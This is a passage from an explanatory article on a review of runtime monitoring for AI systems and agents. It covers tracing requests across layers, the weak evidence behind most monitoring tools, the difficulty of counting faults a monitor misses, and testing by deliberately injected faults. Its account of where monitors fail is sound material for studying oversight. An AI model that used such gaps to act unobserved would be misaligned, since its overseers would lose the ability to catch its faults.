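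Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every layer. In the shop with the stale feed, an engineer could then start from a cancelled order, find the tool call that placed it and see that the stock figure was seven hours old. A program could do part of this by looking for the earliest abnormal event on which the others depend, but it would miss a cause in a layer that nobody monitors.

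### How well anyone has tested these monitors

Most of the monitoring products and methods that companies use or sell come with little evidence that they work. Of the 94 sources, 78 presented a method or tool, and Naveed and colleagues classified them by how their makers had evaluated them:

| Evidence | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
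| Evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

Grey literature accounts for 42 of the 45 sources without an evaluation, and much of it is product websites. One supplier reports that its tool has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which is evidence of wide use but doesn't show how many faults the tool missed. The problem is worst for language models and other generative AI, where two-thirds of the sources are tool websites.

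These figures don't describe monitoring research in general, because the review left out methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulation. That would exclude many of the monitors for aircraft and robots. The review does include the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, as one of the sources with a live evaluation.

False alarms are fairly easy to measure on live traffic, because people can review the alarms. Missed faults are harder to count because no alarm marks them. Naveed and colleagues suggest checking a sample of cases that raised no alarm against expert judgement or later outcomes. The sample must be large when faults are rare. If 1 in 1,000 unflagged tasks contains a fault, reviewers have to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

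They also recommend introducing faults deliberately, for example by corrupting data or breaking a tool, and checking whether the monitors identify the right layer. This is easy and realistic for a stale feed, because an engineer can pause the feed in a test copy of the service. It is less convincing for mistakes in an agent's reasoning, because nobody knows whether the invented mistakes resemble the ones the agent will make. Popov and Strigini raised the same concern about artificial software faults.
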